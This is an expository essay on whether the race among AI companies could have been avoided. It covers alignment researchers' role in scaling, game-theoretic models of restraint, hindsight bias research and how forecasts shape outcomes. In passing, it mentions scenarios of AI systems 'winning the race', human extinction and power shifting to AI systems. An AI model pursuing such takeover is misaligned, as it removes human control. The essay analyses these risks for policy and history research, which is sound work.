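Here "the race" means the open contest, well under way by the end of 2023, to build and release the strongest general-purpose AI models. Ngo argues that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, did much to start it. Amodei led the scaling of OpenAI's language models to GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Some researchers joined WebGPT, the project ChatGPT later grew out of, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. Irving took the case for large language models to DeepMind. Amodei and others then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, whose first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

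Many of these researchers told themselves that someone else would do the work if they didn't. Ngo replies that the person most likely to do it was usually another alignment researcher who was saying the same thing. He thinks they could have criticised their employers publicly, refused to join or stay, and made each decision as though they were choosing for everyone in a similar position. He objects that people who said they wanted to put safety ahead of capabilities achieved something close to the opposite, though he doesn't claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

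Ngo was present for some of these events, and he is frank that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. But much of his account rests on memory and on what colleagues told him, and he is judging motives with the outcome already known.

In a reply on an internet forum, one writer accepts that alignment researchers made serious mistakes but doubts that they had the power to do much better. If winning a dispute inside a company takes the support of half the staff, and 5% agree with you, demanding accountability will mainly show how weak you are. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A joint promise by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would also have left out competitors. By July 2024 Meta had a model close behind Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and a year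 later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3.

This is good evidence about 2023 and later, but Ngo's most important examples date from 2019 and 2020. Alignment researchers didn't need most of the staff on their side then, because several of them were leading or doing the work and could have refused to do it. The last chance for a few dozen people to slow the race may therefore have passed before the events the reply relies on.

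The examples of Meta and xAI also raise a problem of cotenability. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how much such products might be worth. A historian who imagines a past without GPT-3 and ChatGPT can't assume that xAI would still have appeared in 2023 and caught up by 2025.

Whether restraint counts as a minimal rewrite of history depends on what the companies expected to gain from racing, a question Levy approaches with game theory. Suppose two companies get 3 units each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual restraint would require both companies to act against their interests as they saw them, which is not a minimal rewrite by Levy's standard.

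Now suppose that a company racing alone expects only 2 units, because it fears losing control of what it builds. Each company then does best by doing what its rival does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the companies could have reached the better outcome, restraint, if each had expected it from the other. The founders' warnings about human extinction suggest that their beliefs were closer to this second set of numbers, though their confidence that they would be safer winners than their rivals suggests the first.

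### A world without the safety movement

A short fictional history, much discussed among alignment researchers, imagines that the people worried about AI had no influence, rather than that they had more courage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never persuade anyone influential that AI might be catastrophic, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models slowly, as a dull but profitable cloud service. Models trained with about as much computation as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, don't arrive until 2025. Customers treat the models' misbehaviour as a software fault. Then spending rises sharply, and by 2028 the companies have built systems far beyond human ability with almost no research on controlling them.

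If that is right, the safety movement brought the race forward by about three years but also ensured that some people were worried about it when it came. One reader guessed that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, progress would have been only six months to a year behind by 2025, because science fiction, chess computers and falling chip prices had already made many people want to build thinking machines.

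The story's author says it isn't evidence. By Lebow's standards it is close to a miracle counterfactual, since it removes an intellectual movement and three companies. It also requires ASML to license its most advanced chipmaking technology to several other firms, which does not follow from a lack of interest in AI safety. The story is useful because it challenges an assumption on both sides of the argument over Ngo's retrospective, that a world with fewer safety-minded AI companies would have been slower and safer.

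### The strongest case for inevitability

People leave many possible technologies unbuilt, so Altman was wrong when he told *The New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". A stronger version of the claim relies on competition. Suppose a technology gives its users a large commercial or military advantage. Companies that refuse it lose customers, and states that refuse it lose wars or influence. Eventually they either adopt it or stop mattering, so nearly all the companies and states that still matter use it. This can happen without a central plan, and even if nobody wants the result.

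Simultaneous invention supports this view. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would still have had telephones. Similarly, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each enlarged their language models and then trained them on human ratings of their answers. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop that training method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversation instead. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small model trained on ratings to answers from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. But that finding is about the quality of the answers and can't show how investors would have reacted to a slightly worse chatbot.

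The three AI companies weren't independent of each other, so they are weaker evidence than Bell and Gray. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, Jan Leike had moved the other way, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most general form of determinism. It holds that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture is plausible, but it is consistent with human-level AI arriving in 2030 or in 2300, so it can't show that companies had to race for it in the 2020s.

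Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) helps explain why both sides find so much support. Dafoe describes how military and economic competition can force societies down a narrow path, a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. He also argues that how narrow the path looks depends on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies whole societies over centuries will see competition weeding out those that fall behind, while someone who studies one laboratory over three years will see people arguing over what to build. The AI race took place among a handful of organisations in about a decade, so the short-range view is at least as relevant to it.

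### Approaches that people abandoned

Critics of determinism also point to approaches that researchers dropped. In *The AI We Deserve?*, an account of a discussion at Stanford University, the writer Evgeny Morozov challenges the idea that AI could only have developed as it did. His examples include Project Cybersyn, a computer system for managing the Chilean economy under the socialist government of the early 1970s. He also cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that intelligence depends on having a body and can't be reduced to rules, and Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer who compared the AI of his day to a bureaucracy and turned to designing computers around the people who use them.

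*The AI We Deserve?* objects that Morozov doesn't fully explain why these alternatives failed or stayed marginal. Levy's test for neglected options is useful here because the reasons differ. Cybersyn ended after the military coup of 1973, so its end doesn't show whether the technology could have worked. Winograd's ideas did spread, since his student Larry Page drew on them in building Google, but Google later became one of the main competitors in the race, so that path led back to the familiar one. Dreyfus was partly vindicated, because modern neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, but most still have no bodies.

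Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can also win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out for decades because they needed many simple calculations done at once, which the standard processors of the time did poorly. Chipmakers then developed graphics processors for video games, and these happened to suit neural networks well. Heavy investment in chips and software for neural networks later made approaches that needed different hardware harder to try, which is the kind of lock-in that Arthur modelled.

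Hooker's argument shows that an approach's failure doesn't prove it was inferior. It doesn't identify which abandoned approaches would have succeeded with better hardware, and for most of them nobody knows.

A more recent example is DeepMind's turn towards language. In about 2018 one of its teams was building a large virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would develop intelligence by hunting and eating each other, as animals had. DeepMind's senior scientists doubted that language alone could teach a machine enough about the world. According to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival from OpenAI tipped the balance towards language. If he had stayed at OpenAI, DeepMind might have spent longer on virtual worlds. It would probably have changed course anyway after GPT-3 showed in 2020 what language models could do, so his move is better evidence about timing than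 about the final direction.

### Whether, when, in what form and from whom

"It was inevitable" can mean that some such technology would have arrived eventually, or that it would have arrived when it did, in the same form and from the same companies. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, but people often use it to support the second.

A small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that five groups are able to build a popular chatbot, and that each has an independent 20% chance of releasing one in any given year. If n groups keep trying, the chance that at least one succeeds within t years is

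1 − 0.8ⁿᵗ

| Groups that hold back | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 89% | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| One | 59% | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Three | 36% | 59% | 89% | 99% |

Each group can truthfully say that its own restraint would make little difference, because the chance of a release within a year would fall only from 67% to 59%. But if three groups go ahead for that reason, together they raise the chance from 36% to 67%. These figures illustrate Ngo's point about "someone else". The last column supports the determinists, because a chatbot is almost certain within ten years whatever those three groups do.

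The real figures are unknown, and the groups would not be independent. A successful launch prompts imitation, as ChatGPT's did, so holding back might delay competitors by more than the table shows. But investors might move their money to the groups still trying.

The form of the technology and the companies involved are even less certain. A race between Google and Microsoft to sell office software might have produced capable models without public chatbots. A race that began in 2026 would have started with better chips and, perhaps, less safety research. Either might be called an "AI race" despite differing from the one that happened.

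### Three antecedents compared

The table applies the criteria to three changes that people have proposed or could propose. In each case the consequent is that leading AI companies are not in an open race by the end of 2023. The scores are judgements, and new documents could change several of them.

| Criterion | OpenAI keeps ChatGPT private for two years from November 2022 | Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly refuse to build larger language models from 2019 | Worries about AI safety never take hold, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic |
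|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Strong: one company, one product, one date | Fair: needs a list of people and a definition of refusal | Weak: many changes over many years |
| Cotenability | Strong: rivals' technology in late 2022 stays as it was | Fair, if the historian doesn't hold later competitors fixed | Weak: the story also rearranges the chip industry |
| Minimal rewriting | Strong: one postponed launch | Weak: many people must stop believing that others will go ahead | Fails: close to a miracle counterfactual |
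| Fit with theory | Weak: competition favours a launch by somebody else | Fair: a shortage of skilled people can delay a technology, but competitors train replacements | Fair: a slower start is believable, but competition could still produce a race |
| Fit with statistics | Weak: similar products often appear close together | Untested: nobody has a suitable sample | Untested: nobody has a suitable sample |
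| Testable implications | Strong: rivals' launch plans from 2022 would show how long the delay might have lasted | Fair: historians can study how long other projects stalled when key staff left | Weak: no real case is much like it |
| Ferguson's rule | Uncertain: Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI's own deliberations matter here | Fails so far: Ngo reports private opposition to scaling, but no plan for a joint refusal | Fails: nobody at the time was choosing between these worlds |
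| Lebow's second-order test | Weak: another company could start the race within months | Fair until 2023, weaker for later years | Weak: the race starts later and may go faster |
| Verdict | The race could easily have begun later, but this change alone would probably not have prevented it for long | A slower start was possible. Avoiding an open race until the end of 2023 is unproven, but nobody has shown that it was impossible | Useful for exposing assumptions, but no evidence that anyone could have avoided the race |

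## Biases in calling paths closed, and forecasts that change the outcome

Anyone who asks today whether people could have avoided the AI race already knows that they didn't. Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that knowing this makes people more likely to answer "no", usually without noticing its influence.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. About 370 students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one, though for most of these students it was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account, with the four estimates totaling 100%.

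In one group in Fischhoff's study, students who read no outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no outcome. In all 24 such comparisons, estimates for an outcome were higher among students who had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

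Few of the students who were told an outcome called it certain. But as a group, they rated 11.5% of the outcomes that supposedly hadn't happened as having a 0% chance, compared with 8.0% for students who weren't told an outcome.

On average, telling students that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If a pause in 2023 really had a 10% chance, the odds against it were 9 to 1, and doubling them to 18 to 1 would make the chance look like 5%. The distortion would probably be milder here, because the odds rose less for outcomes that students already expected. With the smallest increase Fischhoff found, a factor of 1.2, the 10% would look like about 8.5%.

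The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. One fact in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated its importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. A historian of AI may likewise see investors' enthusiasm in 2022 as decisive because a race followed, when the same enthusiasm would have seemed a passing mood if the market had collapsed.

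Some of this could be reasonable, since an outcome is evidence about the conditions that led to it. To test this, Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher. A further 94 students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A historian who writes that OpenAI's managers must have known what ChatGPT would set off is making the same kind of guess.

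### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as probable, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close.

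Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events and case histories. The average effect of 0.39 may therefore be too high for histories of AI.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the outcome, have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online register of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The register also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to Seda's study that the two may be the same.

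Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment about predictions, with 608 participants. Knowing one result made people more confident that the next would be the same, with an effect size of 0.40 according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Forecasters who hear that one AI agreement has failed may therefore be too quick to dismiss another.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the bias is real but modest. It could lower an estimate from 10% to 5%, but it is unlikely to explain why one historian calls a path wide open and another calls it impossible. The historians' theories are a more likely cause of disagreements that large.

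### Experts and near misses

A close-call counterfactual describes a small change that would have sent history in another direction. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Philip Tetlock found that experts on world politics tended to reject close-call counterfactuals that threatened theories they held. Somebody who believes nuclear deterrence is robust, for example, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war.

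In a second study, experts whose forecasts had failed readily accepted near misses that excused them. A specialist who had predicted that hardliners would regain control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991 and say it had almost worked. Both habits were strongest among experts who preferred simple, settled explanations.

The same person can call one path closed and another nearly taken, depending on which verdict suits their theory. Someone who thinks the AI race was inevitable may deny that a single resignation could have delayed it, then use a single resignation to explain why their prediction about a rival company failed. A historian can test for this bias by imagining an equally small change that favours the other side and checking whether she would accept it.

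In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow also found the opposite error. In separate tasks, they asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day of the missile crisis, and how likely any more violent ending had been. The first set of estimates shows when peace came to seem inevitable, and the second shows when the alternatives came to seem impossible. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two estimates for any given day should add up to 100%.

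When the experts rated all the violent endings together, the totals were only slightly above 100%. Tetlock and Lebow then had experts divide the violent endings into six more specific ones, for example by whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and rate each separately. The six probabilities added up to much more than the experts had given violence as a single category, which pushed the totals well above 100%. A detailed story is easier to picture than "some other ending", and the experts seem to have judged endings more likely because they were easier to picture. Experts who were more open to complexity, and so less inclined to dismiss near misses, were more prone to this inflation.

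The same thing could easily happen in a history of AI. Suppose a historian thinks that, as of early 2019, an open race by the end of 2023 had an 80% chance and "no race" had 20%. She then considers four specific ways of avoiding it:

| Way of avoiding the race | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers refuse to build larger models | 15% |
| Investors lose interest | 10% |
| Governments restrict training | 10% |
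| An accident frightens the companies into stopping | 5% |
| Total for "no race" | 40% |

With the 80% for the race, her probabilities add up to 120%. Part of the excess may be double counting, since an accident could also lead governments to restrict training, so she should first define the four alternatives so that no two can both occur. If the total is still 120%, she could divide everything by 1.2, which would put the race at 67% and its absence at 33%. But that assumes she has inflated both sides in the same proportion, even though she has described only one of them in detail. It would be fairer to split the race into specific versions too, such as one that OpenAI starts and one that Google starts, before rescaling.

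Forecasters tend to overestimate the chance of "no race" when they split it into alternative versions, because they add up the estimates for each version, and to underestimate the chance of a treaty when they split it into successive steps.

### Remedies and how well they work

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, and asking Fischhoff's students to disregard the outcome didn't help much either. The more promising remedies therefore change the information people see when they judge.

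A written record made before the outcome is the most dependable, because it can be used to correct people's memories of what they predicted. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had judged extremely unlikely or impossible did happen, but they remembered almost no such mistakes.

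Before a vote or a product launch, AI forecasters can record which outcomes seem to have no chance and why. Historians can look for records that other people made at the time. They should be careful with later summaries, because even Wikipedia articles tend to make an event look more foreseeable once it has happened. The version of an article from the day before the event is better evidence of what people expected.

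Considering the opposite means explaining how events might have ended differently. It is popular and can reduce hindsight bias, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their average covers several remedies, so this one may still work, but Tetlock and Lebow's results show that it can also push the probabilities people assign to the possible outcomes above 100% in total. Anyone who tries it should check that theirs still add up to 100%.

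Fischhoff used judges who didn't know the result as his standard of comparison, because the result couldn't influence them. Such judges are hard to find for the AI race, because nearly everyone has heard of ChatGPT, but easier to find for an obscure decision, such as whether a small laboratory would publish a model, especially if researchers disguise the names.

Imagining such a judge is a poor substitute for having one. The psychologist Lisa Son asked participants to take the viewpoint of someone who didn't know the answer. Barnard College reports that participants could recognise hindsight bias in others, but the exercise seemed to backfire because they couldn't remember not knowing the answer themselves.

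Removing the outcome from the page may work better. In a German experiment, 90 psychology students read a case that included its outcome and gave that outcome a 59% chance on average. When they judged the same case again with the outcome removed, their average fell to 49%, almost exactly the same as among students who had never learned the outcome. Two weeks later, the 64 students who returned mostly kept to their latest answers. They averaged 54% if the last version they judged had left out the outcome and 63% if it had included it.

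These students knew about hindsight bias from the start and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, a historian loses little if, before writing her conclusions, she writes a summary that stops on the day of the decision and estimates the chances from that summary alone.

Checking that probabilities add up to 100% corrects the inflation that Tetlock and Lebow found, but not hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students had to make their figures add up to 100%, and they did so by giving less probability to the outcomes other than the one they were told had happened.

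### How a forecast can close a path

People who forecast AI policy may influence the governments and companies they write about, whereas Fischhoff's students couldn't change how the Gurkha war ended. For example, a forecast that nobody will cooperate gives everyone a reason not to try.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues that talk of an "AI race" does this. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that form a race. Chess champions may play as hard as they like, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament. Similarly, many companies building AI quickly doesn't prove that speed is the best selfish strategy for any of them. Grace compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get the treasure first, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure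 or soldiers.

Grace (2023) pointed out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself might win the race. Her later essay focuses more on how people use the race metaphor to excuse imposing serious risks on others, and to excuse giving up on coordination because their rivals supposedly can't be persuaded. Both excuses work only if the incentives are those of a race.

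The distinction matters for forecasters. Take again the two companies that fear losing control of what they build, so that each gets 3 units if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and nothing for holding back alone. Let p be the probability, in one company's opinion, that its rival will hold back. Holding back then earns 3p on average, and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if

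3p > 1 + p, so p > 0.5

If each company puts p at 60%, both hold back. But if a respected forecaster announces that restraint has only a 40% chance, and both companies believe it, both race and the forecast looks correct. If the forecaster had said 60%, both would have held back, and that forecast would have looked correct too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 4 units, the companies would race regardless of the forecast. A prediction of a race can therefore be self-fulfilling only when the incentives don't already force the companies to race, and Grace thinks people overlook this case.

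### Ngo's objection to *AI 2040*

Ngo makes a similar criticism of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Ngo consulted part-time for the project, which paid for the critique and asked for it to be published.

The scenario repeatedly assumes that the two countries don't trust each other, and focuses mostly on making their agreement verifiable. Ngo thinks this presents racing as the default and makes anyone who expects restraint look naive. The scenario includes little about the two governments simply behaving sensibly, apart from an aside on a version that starts with domestic regulation. Ngo finds the same assumption in much of the AI safety movement, including its support for export controls against China.

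Ngo expects AI to cause serious political trouble in both the United States and China well before anybody builds superintelligence. American Republicans fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of the population. Those worries could make both governments cautious for their own reasons. Ngo claims only that treating a race as certain makes it more likely, not that a race is impossible.

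The historical comparison is with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory. His wife and daughter believed that he favoured a preemptive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. According to Ngo, von Neumann concluded from an abstract game that war was coming, and overlooked the many practical obstacles that kept the two countries from fighting. His arguments for a first strike also made it harder for them to stay at peace.

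This analogy needs the same caution as any judgement made in hindsight. The superpowers avoided nuclear war, but that doesn't mean the danger was small or that someone in 1950 should have known they would avoid it. The analogy is better evidence for the narrower claim that a forecaster who treats hostility as fixed may recommend something that increases it.

Ngo also objects to the scenario's form. The AI Futures Project meant *AI 2040* as a recommendation but also wanted it to be plausible. The scenario leaves out a slower transfer of power to AI systems, and readers can't tell whether the project dislikes that option or considers it infeasible. Ngo worries that other people will treat better outcomes as politically infeasible because even strong advocates of safety didn't ask for them. Ngo advised the project to remove every date after the agreement takes effect.

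#### Planning for distrust

The natural reply is that governments distrust each other, and a plan that depends on goodwill will fail when they need it most. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post explaining the scenario, describes a plan that relies on inspections instead. The two countries would trace nearly all existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to inspect the other's centres.

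Such measures can make cooperation easier even for pessimists. In the model above, a company that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. Suppose inspections would reveal the rival's cheating early enough to raise that payoff to 0.8 units. Holding back is now better if

3p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1 + p, so p > 1/6 ≈ 0.17

Before the inspections, each company would hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. With inspections, a one in five chance is enough, so a forecast that puts the chance at 40% no longer sets off a race.

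This is a good answer to the charge that planning for distrust is harmful in itself. But it doesn't justify describing distrust as permanent, because inspections also need some trust. Friedman points out that each side would still have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring equipment, and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust the other side not to use inspections to spy. A scenario could include all the inspections in Plan A and still present rivalry as one possibility among several.

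### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. The AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in a permanent concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. If governments took precautions because of it and neither disaster happened, many people would mistakenly say the scenario had been wrong. Hindsight bias would make this mistake easier, because people soon come to see a disaster that didn't happen as impossible all along.

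A forecaster can work out how much a published figure would change the outcome, if she knows how people will react. Suppose an AI disaster has a 40% chance by some date if nobody issues a warning, and every 10 points in a believed forecast lead to precautions that cut the chance by 5 points. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the real chance falls to 20%, and the forecast is twice as high as it should be. The only figure f that is still correct after publication satisfies

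f = 0.40 − 0.5f, so f ≈ 0.27

Publishing 27% would be accurate, but the risk would then be 27% instead of 20%. The forecaster can avoid choosing between accuracy and usefulness by publishing two conditional figures: 40% if nobody takes new precautions, and 20% if governments take a specified set.

### Evidence that a forecast mattered

Even if many people read a forecast before it came true, it may not have influenced events. To show that it did, a historian needs evidence that decision-makers knew of the forecast beforehand and would probably have decided differently without it. Vance read *AI 2027*, but that meets only the first requirement.

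Private records from before and after officials read a forecast are the best evidence of whether it helped to close a path. Suppose minutes show that officials were preparing to propose a joint pause, read a report saying China would never agree, and dropped the proposal for that reason. That would be strong evidence that the report helped to close the path. A public speech citing the report would be much weaker evidence, because officials who had already decided against a pause might cite it as an excuse. Ngo suspects AI companies of using China as this kind of excuse for building larger models.

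Where records are missing, researchers can compare governments that faced the same choice. If only those that had received the forecast gave up, the forecast becomes a more likely cause, provided the governments were otherwise similar. Researchers could also randomly assign officials different forecasts of a rival's behaviour and ask which policies they would support. This would measure the forecasts' effect on stated opinions, but that effect may not carry over to a real negotiation.

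Market reactions, like the fall in AI shares after Amodei's essay, are easier to observe, but they don't show that such statements also change what governments do.

A forecaster who expects to influence the outcome should say what the forecast assumes about people's reactions to it. "A joint pause has a 5% chance while each government expects the other to refuse, and a 25% chance if either makes a public, verifiable offer" shows officials that an offer could make a pause more likely, while "China will never pause" implies that an offer would be pointless. The forecaster should not raise the figure to encourage people or lower it to frighten them, because officials who suspect this can no longer base decisions on it. A forecaster who favors a pause should say so in a separate recommendation.

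## Choosing the probability and the words, and scoring them later

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a forecaster's starting odds, so if she gives a path a probability of zero, no amount of later evidence can raise it. Suppose she finds a memo that is 1,000 times as likely to exist if the path is going to happen as if it isn't. The memo would raise a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 9%, but it would leave a probability of zero unchanged.

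Cromwell's rule is statisticians' name for the advice never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) traces it to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army, before the battle of Dunbar, to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

A forecaster can still say that a plan to keep every AI developer ahead of every other has no chance, because the plan contradicts itself. But most arguments for impossibility also need premises about the world, and the number should allow for their being wrong. Suppose a proof shows that no system of a certain kind can do some task, and the forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance that the proof doesn't fit real systems. If it doesn't fit, she would give the path a 25% chance. Her overall estimate is

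0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

or 1%. Guerzhoy's objection to the proof that human-like AI is unlearnable was of this kind. A record of failure usually leaves more room than a proof, since even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a chance of about 14%.

Small probabilities are hard to judge by feel. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people mostly treat a very unlikely event as having no chance, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Calculating the probability from its parts, as above, at least shows where the number came from.

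### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls further below 0 as the forecast gets worse. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

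The two scores differ greatly in what a wrong zero costs. Take a set of events that each have a true chance of 5%. Someone who always forecasts 0 has an average Brier score of

0.05 × 1² + 0.95 × 0² = 0.0500

and someone who always forecasts 5% has an average of

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

| Forecast, when the true chance is 5% | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score if the event happens | Average logarithmic score (higher is better) |
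|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | minus infinity | minus infinity |
| 0.1% | 0.0499 | −6.91 | −0.346 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | −4.61 | −0.240 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | −3.00 | −0.199 |
| 11% | 0.0511 | −2.21 | −0.221 |

The Brier scores in the first four rows are so close that luck can easily hide the difference. Over 20 such events there is a 36% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said "impossible" every time gets a perfect score and beats the one who was right about the odds. MacKay's formula for how much luck affects the gap between two forecasters implies that the accurate forecaster needs about 300 events before her expected lead is twice the typical effect of luck. A good Brier score over a few dozen questions therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can tell "impossible" from "unlikely".

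The last row is more surprising, because a forecast of 11% gets a worse average Brier score than "never", even though it correctly treats the event as possible. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a true chance below one half, a forecast of 0 scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true chance. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten. A forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 25%, although the first is proved wrong whenever the event happens and the second is only too high. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

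Reporting the true probability earns the best average Brier score, and because the score has a worst possible value, one mistake can't outweigh years of good forecasts. But the logarithmic score is better for judging exclusions, where the most important mistake is giving zero probability to something that then happens. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Its drawback is that a single such mistake leaves a forecaster at minus infinity permanently. MacKay's mathematics department at York used it for a football prediction tournament, and some players who staked everything on late matches finished with that score.

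Prizes can also distort forecasts. As MacKay explains, if only the winner gets a prize, players who are behind near the end do better by exaggerating their confidence. A commentator has a similar incentive to make a bold prediction of "never" if they will be famous if it comes true and soon forgotten if it doesn't.

### Forecasts about things nobody tries

The forecast "if both governments tried to agree on a training limit, they would have a 30% chance of success" can be scored only if both governments try. Most paths that people call impossible are never tried.

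The difference between two conditional forecasts doesn't necessarily measure a policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that a forecaster might expect more Covid deaths if the American government required masks than if it didn't, even while believing that masks save lives, because the government would be more likely to require them in a bad outbreak. Similarly, a forecaster who believes that pausing AI training would prevent disasters might still expect more of them if governments pause, because frightening accidents would make governments pause. Anyone who treated the difference between her two forecasts as the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that pausing causes disasters.

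Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else as it is. Nobody can observe the answer, so they score each forecaster on how well she predicts the median forecast of a separate group of good forecasters. If she expects the others to work hard and judge well, her best strategy is to try to work out the right answer herself.

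They tested the method on ten questions whose answers could be checked, such as oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks later. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and the third knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Rewarding closeness to the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that also covered the forecasters' ranges of uncertainty. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid deaths under eleven policies and two packages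 of policies, and the teams' forecasts converged.

This check is useful but weak for AI governance because it rewards agreement. If both teams wrongly believe that Beijing would refuse any offer, everyone scores well. A forecaster with private evidence also has a reason to ignore that evidence.

We can test her forecast directly on the parts of the path whose outcomes will be known. By 2029 it will be clear whether the two governments opened serious negotiations by the end of 2028. That will test her estimate of the chance that they try, but not of the chance that they succeed.

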